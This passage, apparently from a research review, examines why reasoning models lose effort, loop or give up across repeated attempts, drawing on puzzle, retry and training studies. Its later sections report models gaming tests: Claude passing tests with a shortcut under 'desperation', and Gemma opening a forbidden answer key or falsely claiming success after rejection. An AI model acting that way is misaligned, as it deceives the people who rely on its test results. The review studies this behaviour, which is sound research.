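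| Qwen2.5-Coder | 94.2 | 95.1 | 94.5 |

With the same number of attempts, every model did better with at least one of the two fresh starts. Llama 3.1 8B gained the most, solving 16 more problems. Many of the smaller differences were only one or two problems and could be due to chance. The two results below the baseline were each lower by one problem.

The test supports fresh starts more strongly than the formula for timing them. The earlier restart point worked better for six models and the later one for three. The test also included no comparison with a simple fixed rule, such as restarting after every second failure, or with six independent attempts. The results fit the finding of Zhao and colleagues that more rounds did not increase the number of algorithms found, but more trials might.

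A fresh start removes the failed attempts and also gives the model a new chance to begin with a better approach. That new chance would help even if the only harm from old failures was keeping the model on its first approach.

Effectiveness can also decay when failures do not accumulate in the context. Adnan, Xu and Kuhn built a system that showed the model only the problem, its most recent attempt and the error message. The share of remaining problems solved still fell with each attempt in all three models they analyzed, and for GPT-4 it was close to zero by the third. A growing record of failures cannot have caused this decline. Adnan and colleagues suggest that stronger models solve most of what they can early on, which leaves fewer solvable problems for later attempts.

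### Falling success without a change in behavior

A calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, 50 easy and 50 hard. On each attempt, it has an 80 percent chance of solving an easy task and a 5 percent chance of solving a hard one. These chances are the same on the fifth attempt as on the first. The table gives the expected numbers.

| Attempt | Easy tasks left | Hard tasks left | Tasks solved | Success rate among unsolved tasks |
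|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 42.5 | 42.5% |
| 2 | 10.0 | 47.5 | 10.4 | 18.0% |
| 3 | 2.0 | 45.1 | 3.9 | 8.2% |
| 4 | 0.4 | 42.9 | 2.5 | 5.7% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 40.7 | 2.1 | 5.1% |

In this example, the success rate falls by four fifths in three attempts only because the easy tasks disappear from the pool. This decline corresponds to a λ of about 0.82, well within the range Adnan and Kuhn fitted to real models. Under their rule, the model would get a fresh start after one or two debugging attempts, but restarting would not help here because the chance of success on each task is the same in a new conversation.

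The decay curves alone cannot show whether differences in difficulty fully explain the decay, but the larger gains from fresh starts suggest that they do not for some models.

The same problem affects a mathematical model of failed retries by Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*. It assumes that an agent succeeds with probability p₀ on its first attempt and with a lower probability p₁ on every later one, because the failed attempts contaminate its context. The chance of at least one success in K attempts is then

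1 − (1 − p₀) × (1 − p₁)^(K−1)

Yang applied this formula to published results for Verdent, a coding agent that solved 76.1 percent of a set of real software problems on the first attempt and 81.2 percent within three. If every attempt on every problem had a 76.1 percent chance of success, three attempts should have solved 98.6 percent. The formula gives the actual 81.2 percent only if p₁ is 11.3 percent.

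The close match is not evidence of contamination, because p₁ was chosen to make the formula fit. Differences in difficulty between problems can produce the same two figures. If the agent had about a 94 percent chance per attempt on 81 percent of the problems and no chance on the rest, it would also solve about 76 percent on the first attempt and 81 percent within three.

Yang's comparison with another agent, USEagent, shows how much problem difficulty matters. USEagent made independent attempts, with nothing carried over between them. It solved 33.2 percent of problems on the first attempt and 49.5 percent within five. If every attempt at every problem had the same chance of success, it would have solved 86.7 percent within five. Yang attributes this shortfall to differences in difficulty but Verdent's to contamination. The formula also cannot test whether clearing the context helps, because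 it already assumes that later attempts in the same context are worse.

A fairer test would take the tasks that remain unsolved after a few rounds and try each one again, both in the old conversation and in a new one. Any difference in success would then come from the conversation and not from the choice of tasks.

Differences in difficulty are a less likely explanation for shrinking outputs. If models write more on harder problems, the average length should rise as the easy tasks drop out. In experiments by Rodionov and colleagues, Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning was more than three times as long on olympiad problems as on an easier set when the prompt contained no unrelated text. A fall in length over the rounds is therefore better evidence that a model's behavior has changed than a fall in its success rate.

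## Effort and quitting within a single attempt

Models can also cut their effort on a first attempt, before the context contains any failures. Difficulty alone cannot explain a decline over rounds, because the problem stays the same throughout a trial. But each failure could lead the model to treat the problem as harder, so the way models respond to hard problems may help explain thought collapse.

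### Effort on harder puzzles

The first prominent evidence came from *The Illusion of Thinking*, by researchers at Apple. They used four puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the model moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one.
- In Checker Jumping, it swaps the red and blue checkers in a row.
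- In River Crossing, it ferries actors and their agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there.
- In Blocks World, it rearranges stacks of blocks.

The reasoning models, which included o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could write up to 64,000 tokens. As the puzzles grew, the models' reasoning at first got longer. It began to get shorter near the puzzle size at which accuracy fell to almost zero, although most of the token budget was unused. The drop was most pronounced in o3-mini and milder in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers concluded that there is a limit to how far these models can scale up their reasoning.

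### Output limits, tools and impossible puzzles

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) argued that the models were avoiding long answers. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with N disks takes at least 2^N − 1 moves, and Lawsen estimated 10 tokens per move. At that rate, 12 disks need about 41,000 tokens and 13 disks need about 82,000, which exceeds the token limit. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves, several models succeeded with 15 disks in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials.

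But the models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and the eight-disk solution needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this gap and suggests that models misjudge how much room they have for output. The Apple researchers replied that the errors came early. With ten disks, the first wrong move was typically around move 100 of 1,023. Accuracy also didn't improve when the researchers put the solution algorithm in the prompt.

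Lawsen's objection to River Crossing was stronger. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet the researchers originally counted these cases as failures. The revised version leaves them out, along with Tower of Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks. The researchers argue that their conclusion still holds because most models failed with just three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 moves to solve.

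Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, pointed out that small errors add up. A model that gets each move right 99.99 percent of the time has only a 44 percent chance of completing the 8,191 moves for 13 disks. With eight disks, its chance would be 97.5 percent, and would fall to 5 percent only if the model made a mistake about once in 85 moves. Accumulated error could therefore explain why a less reliable model's accuracy falls, but not why the model writes less.

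Khan and colleagues also gave o4-mini solvable River Crossing puzzles without access to tools. It solved only the trivial ones and sometimes concluded that a puzzle was "logically impossible". With a Python interpreter, it solved puzzles of the same kind, including one with five pairs and a boat for three. Calling a solvable puzzle impossible looks like external attribution, but the model's own unsuccessful search seems to have prompted it, not a result from a test program. The experiment was too small to show how common this is.

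In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the output-limit explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a small, fixed number of Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, each time continuing from the position it had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. The average number of tokens per request rose with the number of disks while the model could solve the puzzle, then fell. The length of the required answer cannot explain this drop, because it was the same for every request.

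In the same study, effort did not always fall. When two copies of the model took turns, they started to struggle at four disks but kept using many tokens, often moving disks back and forth endlessly. In River Crossing, the model easily solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It used the most tokens on puzzles with four or five pairs and a boat for three, which it also failed most often.

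### Evidence from models of 2026

Newer models show a similar decline on much harder problems. In *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026) gave models 113 mathematics problems, only ten of which had known solutions. The models had one attempt at almost every problem, so earlier failures could not have influenced them. The table shows average output in tokens.

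| Model | Correct attempts | Failed attempts | Failed attempts, easier problems | Failed attempts, harder problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43,800 | 82,400 | 101,700 | 73,900 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24,700 | 63,000 | 79,100 | 54,800 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16,300 | 23,100 | 31,300 | 19,900 |

Failed attempts were longer than correct ones, but they got shorter as the problems got harder. In GPT-5.4 Pro, their length first rose and then fell. Wang and colleagues interpret the decline as models giving up sooner. The comparison is less controlled than in the puzzles, because the researchers graded difficulty by their own judgment and the harder problems also differ from the easier ones in other ways.

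Shorter attempts did not necessarily explore less. The open-weight models switched strategies more often on harder problems, and their incorrect attempts used a larger share of tokens for exploration than their correct ones. In thought collapse, by contrast, attempts contain fewer ideas as they get shorter.

Larger problems do not reduce effort as long as the model can solve them. In *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.2 had near-perfect accuracy on several simple reasoning tasks, and its reasoning grew in proportion to input size. The drop in effort therefore seems to depend on whether a problem exceeds the model's ability.

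### Models that keep going

Many models keep working on a problem even when it is beyond their ability. *Knowing When to Quit* tested this in five open-weight models, including Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V3.2, using Countdown, a task in which a model has to combine a set of numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. The researchers made the task harder by increasing the set from three numbers to eight.

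With ordinary instructions, the models almost never declined to answer, although Qwen3-8B got more than 65 percent of the eight-number tasks wrong. Encouraging them to admit when they could not solve a task had only a small effect. Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2 sometimes admitted this, but gpt-oss-120b never did.

The researchers call these failed attempts futile reasoning. The most common kind was a subtly flawed derivation, in which a model might use the number 6 twice and then confirm that it had used every number only once. In another 30 to 40 percent, the model kept making new attempts, in one case until it reached the 32,000-token limit. The rest repeated the same steps, and their share fell from 13 to 2 percent as the tasks got harder.

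Reasoning on Countdown also got longer as the puzzles got harder. One trained version of Qwen3-8B, which almost never reported failure, wrote an average of 2,240 tokens on puzzles with four numbers, 4,948 with six and 7,042 with eight.

The tasks may explain the difference from the Apple results. In Countdown, the model can always try another combination, which takes only a line or two. In the Tower of Hanoi, it has to carry out one long sequence in which every move depends on the last. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it would mean that thought collapse is less likely on problems that offer many quick things to try.

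### Training models to stop

Reinforcement learning usually gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A model then loses nothing by guessing and gains nothing by admitting failure. *Knowing When to Quit* proposes a method called CaRL, which gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an admission of failure and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns an average of

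p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

so declining is better whenever p is below 50 percent.

These rewards can teach a model to decline only if it sometimes declines during training. CaRL therefore creates examples of declining from failed attempts. It keeps the reasoning but replaces the final answer with an apology and a short summary of what the model tried. It then adds this edited version to the training data with a reward of 0, alongside the original with a reward of −1.

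The researchers trained two Qwen3 models on Countdown and also tested them on Sudoku. In the table, "unadmitted failures" is the percentage of unsolved tasks on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Accuracy is also in percent.

| Model and training | Countdown accuracy | Countdown unadmitted failures | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku unadmitted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | 59.7 | 65.5 | 46.9 | 89.4 |
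| Qwen3-8B, standard rewards | 64.1 | 99.0 | 43.3 | 85.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, new rewards alone | 62.7 | 99.0 | 44.6 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, CaRL | 61.0 | 7.0 | 46.3 | 43.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, original | 63.3 | 78.6 | 50.8 | 80.5 |
| Qwen3-14B, standard rewards | 56.4 | 95.0 | 43.6 | 83.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, new rewards alone | 68.2 | 23.0 | 48.4 | 79.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, CaRL | 67.3 | 1.0 | 44.9 | 36.0 |

On Countdown, CaRL nearly eliminated failures that the models didn't admit, without reducing accuracy. The smaller model needed the edited examples, because with the new rewards alone it guessed almost every time. The effect carried over only partly to Sudoku, where the larger model's accuracy fell by almost six points.

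CaRL also made Qwen3-8B's responses 25 percent shorter on a set of graduate-level science questions, while accuracy fell by only 1.5 points. Shorter responses can therefore come from a model learning to stop, as well as from thought collapse.

### Repetition loops

Some models get stuck repeating themselves. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg et al., 2025; presented at ICML 2026) tested open-weight reasoning models on AIME problems at different temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its tokens, and at zero the model always chooses the most likely one. The study counted a response as a loop if the same 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times.

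All the models looped at low temperatures, and smaller models did so more often. At temperature zero, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30 percent of its responses, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose outputs it had learned from, looped in 4 percent. Hard problems made loops more likely. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51 percent of its responses to the hardest problems and 13 percent of its responses to the easiest.

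Pipis and colleagues propose two ways in which imperfect learning leads to loops. In the first, the model has learned an easy step that achieves nothing but cannot identify the useful one. Suppose the training examples take a useful step 70 percent of the time and restate a known fact 30 percent of the time. If the model cannot distinguish the useful step from four others, it splits the 70 percent evenly among the five, giving each 14 percent. Restating the fact is then the most likely choice, so at temperature zero the model restates it every time.

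In the second, a model favors the same option whenever it reaches a similar point. OpenThinker3-1.5B did something like this on a problem about numbers divisible by 22. It made a mistake, reached a contradiction and started over, then made the same mistake again. Each repetition also makes a model more likely to continue the pattern, so loops are hard to escape.

The first mechanism might help explain why a model keeps returning to Bellman–Ford. After the researchers suppressed Dijkstra's algorithm, the model may have had several vague alternatives, none of which it was as likely to try as the method it knew well. This is a conjecture, because Pipis and colleagues demonstrated the mechanism in small models trained on an artificial task.

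Higher temperatures removed most loops, but the smaller models still wrote much longer responses than their teacher. Loops can also make extra reasoning harmful. In *CLASHarness* (2026), a test of models that operate computers, raising Gemini 3.5 Flash from low to high reasoning effort cut its success rate from 13.5 to 3.0 percent. Repetitive reasoning used up its 20 permitted steps. Of the other nine models compared, five improved with more effort and four did not change.

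A looping model produces few new ideas, as in thought collapse, but its output gets longer.

### Recovering from a bad start

Stopping would matter less if models could reliably recover from mistakes while reasoning. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this on versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They wrote the beginning of a model's reasoning and let the model continue. The inserted text was empty rambling, reasoning about an unrelated question, reasoning about a slightly altered question, or a wrong solution to the right question.

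When asked directly, most of the models could tell that the first three kinds of text were unhelpful. But they tended to continue from it when it appeared in their own reasoning, and in the worst case they lost 92 percent of their original accuracy. Larger models were better at recognizing short irrelevant passages but worse at recovering from them.

The researchers read 30 cases in which the largest model failed after a short irrelevant passage. In 29 of them, the model paused to reconsider at least once, but it checked only its current line of reasoning and did not notice that it was solving the wrong problem. Adding "But wait, let me think again" helped most after wrong solutions and long passages about an altered question, but even then accuracy reached at most about half its normal level. The Dijkstra transcript contains a similar gap between recognizing a problem and acting on it.

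Models also recover from some of their own mistakes. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* used GPT-4o to find failures in the reasoning of small open-weight models. The table shows how often responses with at least one detected failure still reached the correct answer.

| Test | Reasoning models | Ordinary models |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 40.8% | 17.8% |
| VisualPuzzles (visual reasoning) | 23.0% | 8.4% |
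| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 16.8% | 6.3% |
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 45.9% | 47.5% |
| MMMU (knowledge questions with images) | 32.9% | 33.8% |
| LogiQA2 (logic) | 11.1% | 24.5% |

Reasoning models had an advantage only in the first three tests. The recovery figures probably overstate how often models recover, because the failures include lucky guesses, which are correct by definition. Even with these guesses counted, most responses with a detected failure ended in a wrong answer, so a model that has gone wrong may do better to start again than to keep reasoning.

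### When stopping is the right choice

Another attempt is worthwhile if its expected benefit exceeds its cost. If p is the chance that the next attempt succeeds, V the value of a solution and c the cost of the attempt, a model should continue while

p × V > c

Suppose a solution is worth $10 and an attempt costs $0.20. Another attempt is then worthwhile if its chance of success is above 2 percent.

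Each failure should lower the estimate of p, because it is evidence that the problem is out of reach. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the model can solve the problem at all, and that if it can, each attempt has a 30 percent chance of success. The next attempt's chance of success is then as follows.

| Failures so far | Chance that the next attempt succeeds | Expected benefit | Worth its $0.20 cost? |
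|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.0% | $1.50 | Yes |
| 3 | 7.7% | $0.77 | Yes |
| 5 | 4.3% | $0.43 | Yes |
| 7 | 2.3% | $0.23 | Yes |
| 8 | 1.6% | $0.16 | No |

In this example, the model should stop after eight failures. If a solution were worth $100, the model should continue well beyond that. A useful diagnosis could raise p again, so a model should not stop just because it has failed a certain number of times.

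The same reasoning applies to the length of one attempt. An easy puzzle needs little thought, a harder one needs more, and extra thought doesn't help with one beyond the model's ability. A model that used its tokens sensibly would think longer as puzzles got harder, then less once they were too hard, which is the pattern the Apple researchers found. Their study cannot show whether the models admitted failure when they stopped, because it analyzed only responses in the requested format, which included a list of moves, and would have excluded an admission without one.

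Whether to submit an answer is a separate decision that depends on who checks the result. If nobody does, a wrong answer can do harm. CaRL's rewards treat that harm as equal to the benefit of a correct answer, so declining has the higher expected reward when the chance of success is below 50 percent. If a wrong answer did nine times as much harm as a correct one did good, the model should answer only when it is more than 90 percent sure.

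If a test program catches every mistake, a wrong submission wastes little more than the tokens used to produce it. A model with a 40 percent chance of success on each independent attempt would then solve the problem within eight attempts 98 percent of the time. Training it to decline whenever its chance is below 50 percent would lose most of those successes. The Dijkstra task had such a test program, so a new idea was worth submitting even if it would probably fail.

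An honest admission of failure counts as justified stopping, rather than thought collapse, only if the model also gives a roughly correct estimate of its remaining chance of success. An experimenter can check the estimate by running the same task many times and comparing the stated chance with how often the model succeeds.

Reasoning models may not be especially good at such estimates. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* found that reasoning models' confidence matched the strength of their reasoning in 66.1 percent of responses on MATH-500, compared with 67.9 percent for ordinary models. The estimates may also get worse during a long trial, because Rodionov and colleagues found that unrelated text in the context made a model more confident in the same reasoning.

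A model can also give up too early on problems that look hopeless. GPT-5.6 Sol Max found new solutions to six of the 103 unsolved problems in the study by Wang and colleagues. A success rate of about 6 percent is low, but a new mathematical result could easily be worth another attempt.

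## Evidence from training and from inside the model

How a model responds to failure depends partly on what its training rewarded. Most reinforcement learning rewards correct results, which gives the model little guidance on how to think after a wrong one. Researchers have also looked inside models for patterns of activity that change as failures accumulate and might affect what the model does next.

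### Thought collapse during training

In the card game that Wei and colleagues used, a model sees a picture of four playing cards and has to build a formula that equals 24. At each step, it writes a thought and then adds one number or operator. A correct formula earns 10 points, while an illegal move or a wrong formula loses 1 point. Success can take more than ten steps, so a weak model rarely earns the 10 points.

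The reward depends only on the model's moves, although its thoughts are much longer. As the thoughts lost their variety, the model wrote that it should add a 10 to the formula, and then did so, regardless of the cards. This happened at two stages of training. A larger model declined in the same way, and training for twice as long did not help. The problem rarely appeared in simpler card games that take no more than about five steps.

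To prevent the collapse, Wei and colleagues used a method they called GTR, which added GPT-4o as a corrector. At each step, GPT-4o checked whether the model had read the cards correctly and reasoned soundly, and rewrote the thought if not. It could also run a program that lists the formulas equal to 24. The model learned to imitate the corrected thoughts, while reinforcement learning continued to train its moves.

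The corrector was slow and expensive, so in a follow-up, *GTR-Turbo*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced it with a teacher made from the model itself. They saved a copy after each update and merged the parameters of all the earlier copies. The merged model played better and more steadily than the latest copy. One version of the method trained the model to imitate the teacher's thoughts, and the other reduced the model's reward when its thoughts strayed from what the teacher was likely to write.

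The table shows the percentage of card games solved. The first study used a LLaVA model and the second used a stronger Qwen model, both with about 7 billion parameters.

| Training | LLaVA, first study | Qwen2.5-VL, follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.0 | 22.0 |
| Rewards for moves only | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Imitation of corrected thoughts only | 11.0 | not reported |
| GTR, with GPT-4o as corrector | 17.5 | 44.5 |
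| Merged teacher, imitation | not tested | 48.0 |
| Merged teacher, reward for staying close | not tested | 53.5 |

The damage is clearest in the Qwen results, where training on moves alone destroyed most of an ability the model already had. The merged teacher prevented this without any knowledge from a stronger model. The better version also took 89 hours instead of GTR's 191, at an estimated extra cost of $115 instead of $308.

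The gain from the original corrector is harder to interpret, because GPT-4o also supplied knowledge of the game. A model trained only to imitate GPT-4o's thoughts, without any reinforcement learning, reached a success rate of 11 percent. The corrector also helped in a simpler game where collapse was not evident, raising success from 48 to 94.5 percent. But the guidance had to continue throughout training, because the model's reasoning tended to become inconsistent again when the researchers gradually reduced it.

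GTR shows that reasoning can decay when training rewards only outcomes. Thought collapse during use may have a related origin, because such training gives a model no credit for trying a useful new idea after a failure if that attempt also fails. But GTR does not explain why attempts shrink within one conversation. Collapse in training also differs in that starting a new conversation cannot undo it, because the damage is in the model's parameters.

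### Training on single attempts

A closer parallel is a model that Liu and colleagues trained with one attempt per problem. It usually repeated its wrong answer when told to try again. They also compared publicly available models before and after reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of each model's answers that differed from all its earlier answers to the same question.

| Training method and model size | Before | After |
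|---|---|---|
| DAPO, 32 billion parameters | 78.0 | 65.7 |
| PPO, 7 billion | 57.6 | 51.7 |
| Dr. GRPO, 1.5 billion | 38.0 | 15.4 |
| GRPO, 0.5 billion | 34.0 | 24.3 |

Variety fell in every case, but the small models often repeated themselves even before this training. The figures can't be used to rank the methods, because the models also differ in size.

Liu and colleagues attribute the repetition to reinforcement learning, which concentrates probability on fewer answers. If a model gives answer y with probability q(y), the chance that two independent attempts match is the sum of q(y)² over all answers. A model that gives its most likely answer half the time would give it five times in a row in 3 percent of cases. If it gave that answer 93 percent of the time, five in a row would occur in 70 percent of cases.

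The calculation assumes that rejections have no effect on the model, so it cannot explain a decline between round 2 and round 20.

Liu and colleagues' remedy was to let the model practice on several attempts. During training, it could try each problem up to five times, and it saw a message such as "try again" after every wrong answer. An attempt at a problem earned

γ^t − w × (1 − E/T)

where t is the number of the attempt that succeeded, E the number of different answers, T the number of attempts and w the weight of the penalty for repetition. If no attempt succeeded, the first term was zero. With γ set to 0.5, each additional attempt halved the reward for a correct answer.

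Across five small models, practice with several attempts raised success within five attempts by 5.5 to 10.9 percentage points on the kind of mathematics problems used in training. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, success rose from 79.7 to 88.5 percent. The share of answers that were not repeats rose from 80 to more than 90 percent as training progressed. The benefit often carried over to other subjects, but when the same Qwen model trained on trivia questions instead, practice with several attempts lowered its results on three of nine tests.

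Some of the improvement was unrelated to rejection, because the models also did better on their first attempt. The repetition penalty depends only on answers, so a model could avoid it by changing a number without trying a new idea. The study also did not track the length of each attempt. An experimenter could test whether training on single attempts contributes to thought collapse by training two copies of a reasoning model, one on single attempts and one on several, and comparing how their output changes over 20 rounds of an unfamiliar task.

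### Penalties for long answers

Long reasoning is expensive, so developers sometimes subtract a penalty for length from the reward. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, studied a simple version:

reward = y − L / L_max

Here, y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, L is the length of the reasoning and L_max is the maximum length allowed. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, a failed attempt of 8,000 tokens gets a reward of −0.5 and one of 800 tokens gets −0.05. A model that cannot solve a problem therefore gets a higher reward the sooner it stops.

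The training method can strengthen this pressure. GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, samples a group of attempts at each problem, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and divides the result by the spread of the rewards. If every attempt fails, the rewards differ only by the length penalty, so the whole update pushes the model toward shorter failures. Dividing by the spread magnifies small differences, so even a small penalty then has a large effect.

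Other formulas avoid most of this pressure. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) applies its length penalty only to correct answers, so all failures score zero. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) penalizes a failed attempt for its length only as it approaches the output limit. Whether a length penalty encourages a model to quit therefore depends on how the penalty treats wrong answers.

The experimental evidence is mixed. After training with the simple formula, Qwen3-1.7B wrote less on problems of every difficulty. Its accuracy on the hardest ones barely changed, as one would expect if it was cutting short attempts that would have failed anyway. But Qwen3-4B's reasoning got shorter at first and then longer again, mainly because its wrong answers grew. He et al. suspect that continued pressure for brevity had damaged the model's ability to complete a valid solution.

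According to *Mitigating Overthinking through Reasoning Shaping* (2025), the penalty can come to dominate training, and accuracy then gradually falls. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) mentions that the developers of Light-R1 limited the reward for brevity to prevent a "length collapse" early in training.

Moderate length penalties can improve accuracy while shortening answers. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with penalties of different strengths. The best model trained with a penalty solved 24.7 percent of AIME 2024 problems using about 6,600 tokens per answer, compared with 19.5 percent and more than 12,000 tokens without a penalty. Penalties that cut answers much further lowered accuracy. In a study by He and colleagues, length mattered most on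 problems that a model solves between a quarter and three quarters of the time, so stopping too early would do the most harm on those problems.

All these experiments used single attempts. They show that training can make failures shorter, but a habit of brevity would shorten the first attempt as well as the twentieth. To make attempts get shorter over rounds, it would have to combine with something that changes during the trial, such as growing evidence that the model can't solve the problem.

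### Distress under repeated rejection

Gemma's distressed language under repeated rejection also depends on training. Soligo and colleagues compared three model families before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. They cut off 20 highly frustrated Gemma replies partway, paraphrased the openings and had each model continue them.

The Gemma, Qwen and OLMo model families expressed similar levels of distress before post-training. Post-training increased distress in Gemma and reduced it in Qwen and OLMo. When continuing a reply to a number puzzle that had been cut off early, the post-trained Gemma introduced strong frustration in 6 percent of continuations, compared with 2 percent for Gemma before post-training and 0 percent for the post-trained Qwen and OLMo models.

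Further training on just 280 pairs of replies largely removed the problem. Each pair had one calm and one frustrated response to the same puzzle, and the researchers trained Gemma to prefer the calm one. Across all their tests, the share of highly frustrated responses fell from 35 to 0.3 percent, with no loss of accuracy on mathematics and science questions. But when the retrained model had to continue a reply that was already extremely distressed, 38 percent of its continuations were still highly frustrated.

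This is only weak evidence that distress makes models give up. The number puzzles had no solution, so a model that stopped and said so was right. The researchers scored emotional language rather than effort, and they describe most of the responses as self-criticism without a change in behavior. But after repeated rejections, Gemini Flash announced that it would stop revising its work and would not respond to further messages such as "Wrong". A few quotations are not enough to establish how often distress leads models to give up openly like this. To test whether the calmer Gemma keeps trying for longer than the original, researchers could give both models the same difficult but solvable problems.

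### An internal measure that rises with failure

A model's words may not reflect the internal activity that drives its behavior. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes a more direct way to measure that activity. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters experiencing 171 different emotions. They fed the stories back into the model and recorded the pattern of internal activity typical of each emotion. They could then measure how active a pattern was during other tasks, or strengthen it artificially, which is called steering.

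In one test, the model had to write a program to sum a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. The "desperate" pattern was weak during the first attempt, grew stronger after each failure and peaked when the model considered cheating. It subsided after the model found a shortcut that passed the tests without properly solving the task.

In steering experiments on a set of similar tasks, strengthening the "desperate" pattern made cheating more common, and strengthening the "calm" pattern made it less common. Jhaveri and colleagues, citing the full study, report that steering toward desperation raised the rate of cheating from 5 to 70 percent.

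The measured effect was cheating, and a model that cheats is still trying to pass the tests. A model in thought collapse may instead resubmit a program that it expects to fail. The same internal state might lead a model to give up when no shortcut is available, but the experiments did not test that.

The rise after each failure may have other causes. In another session, the "desperate" pattern became active when Claude noticed it was using up its token budget, which can happen in any long task. Anthropic found that the patterns mostly reflect the emotional content of the text the model is processing or about to write, so part of the rise may come from the conversation being increasingly about failure.

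In some cases, steering a model toward desperation increased cheating while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. Qwen models rarely express distress, but a similar state could in principle affect Qwen3-4B-Thinking without appearing in its words. This makes frustration a more plausible cause of thought collapse than the models' language suggests.

### Rejection, quitting and rule-breaking

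Jhaveri and colleagues tested the effect of rejection without steering the model. In 72 scenarios, Gemma 3 27B received up to seven rejections or the same number of neutral replies. It then had an opportunity to misbehave by quitting, claiming to have solved an impossible puzzle, agreeing with a false statement or opening a forbidden answer key, depending on the scenario.

The model misbehaved in 65 percent of cases after seven rejections and 49 percent after seven neutral replies. Both conversations had the same number of turns, so length cannot explain the difference. Almost all of the increase came from opening the answer key, which became 38 percentage points more common. As in Anthropic's experiment, failure made the model more likely to keep trying by improper means, and there was little sign that it quit more often.

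Internal measures of frustration and desperation also rose after rejection. When either measure was one standard deviation higher, the odds of misbehavior were about 31 percent higher. Frustration in the model's words did not predict misbehavior, which is another reason not to rely on language alone.

But the measures may accompany the behavior without causing it. Steering Gemma toward desperation lowered misbehavior from 45 to 41 percent, and steering in a random direction had about the same effect. The steering was weak, so this is limited evidence against a causal role.

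The frustration in the model's words was also brief, falling almost to zero when the user asked an unrelated question about a refrigerator, although the model's answers to a mood questionnaire stayed more negative. If effort depends on a state that passes this quickly, a short interruption might restore it without starting over.

Jhaveri and colleagues also tried to reduce the effects of rejection through training. One method trained the model on its own correct solutions, retold in a neutral tone, and on practice in finding errors. It cut misbehavior by 16 points in identical conversations, but the model also misbehaved less after neutral replies. Only two methods reduced the extra misbehavior caused by rejection, and both made the model worse at correcting mistakes. After one of them, training toward a joyful character, the model caught 24.5 percent of planted errors, down from 40.5 percent.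 Making a model less sensitive to rejection may therefore make it less responsive to evidence that it is wrong.

An experiment by Han, Chalmers and Izmailov, which Jhaveri and colleagues summarize, comes closer to the behavior seen in thought collapse. They steered a model along an internal direction that tracks how well it is doing relative to its goals, and its confidence, backtracking and refusals of harmless requests changed together. Less backtracking and more refusals would look much like thought collapse, but the experiment changed the model's internal state artificially and did not test whether repeated failure has the same effect.

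### A direct test

Training on single attempts may explain why models respond poorly to rejection, and internal measurements show that failure can change a model's state. The evidence does not connect this change to a loss of effort. Testing that connection would require measuring or altering the state while a model repeatedly attempts one solvable task.

The Dijkstra task would be suitable. In each round, the experimenter would record the internal measures, the output length and the number of different approaches, both in ordinary trials and in trials where solved problems replace the failed rounds.

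The experimenter would then steer the model toward calm or desperation in a late round, leaving the conversation unchanged, and compare the effect with steering in a random direction. If steering toward calm made the model try new approaches again, the state would be a cause of the decline. If it only made the output longer, the state would affect how much the model writes but not how widely it searches. The task should also give the model a permitted way to decline, so that the experimenter can count honest stopping, resubmission of failed programs and cheating separately.

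## Reports from agents in use

People who leave agents running for hours or days have described behavior that resembles thought collapse. Their reports show that this behavior occurs outside experiments designed to produce it. They cannot show how often it occurs, because observers tend to write up the most striking episodes and rarely record how much an agent wrote in each attempt.

### Abandoned experiments in Agon

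Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account in *AGON*. Their system, Agon, turns a short description of a research topic into a draft paper. A scientist agent plans experiments, other agents write and run the code, and an auditor checks the results. A dispatcher, also a language model following written instructions, reads the state of each project and decides what happens next.

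Over three months of use in more than ten fields, the builders saw Agon stop trying in several ways:

- After a first experiment with a negative result, the system concluded that the idea was infeasible and stopped.
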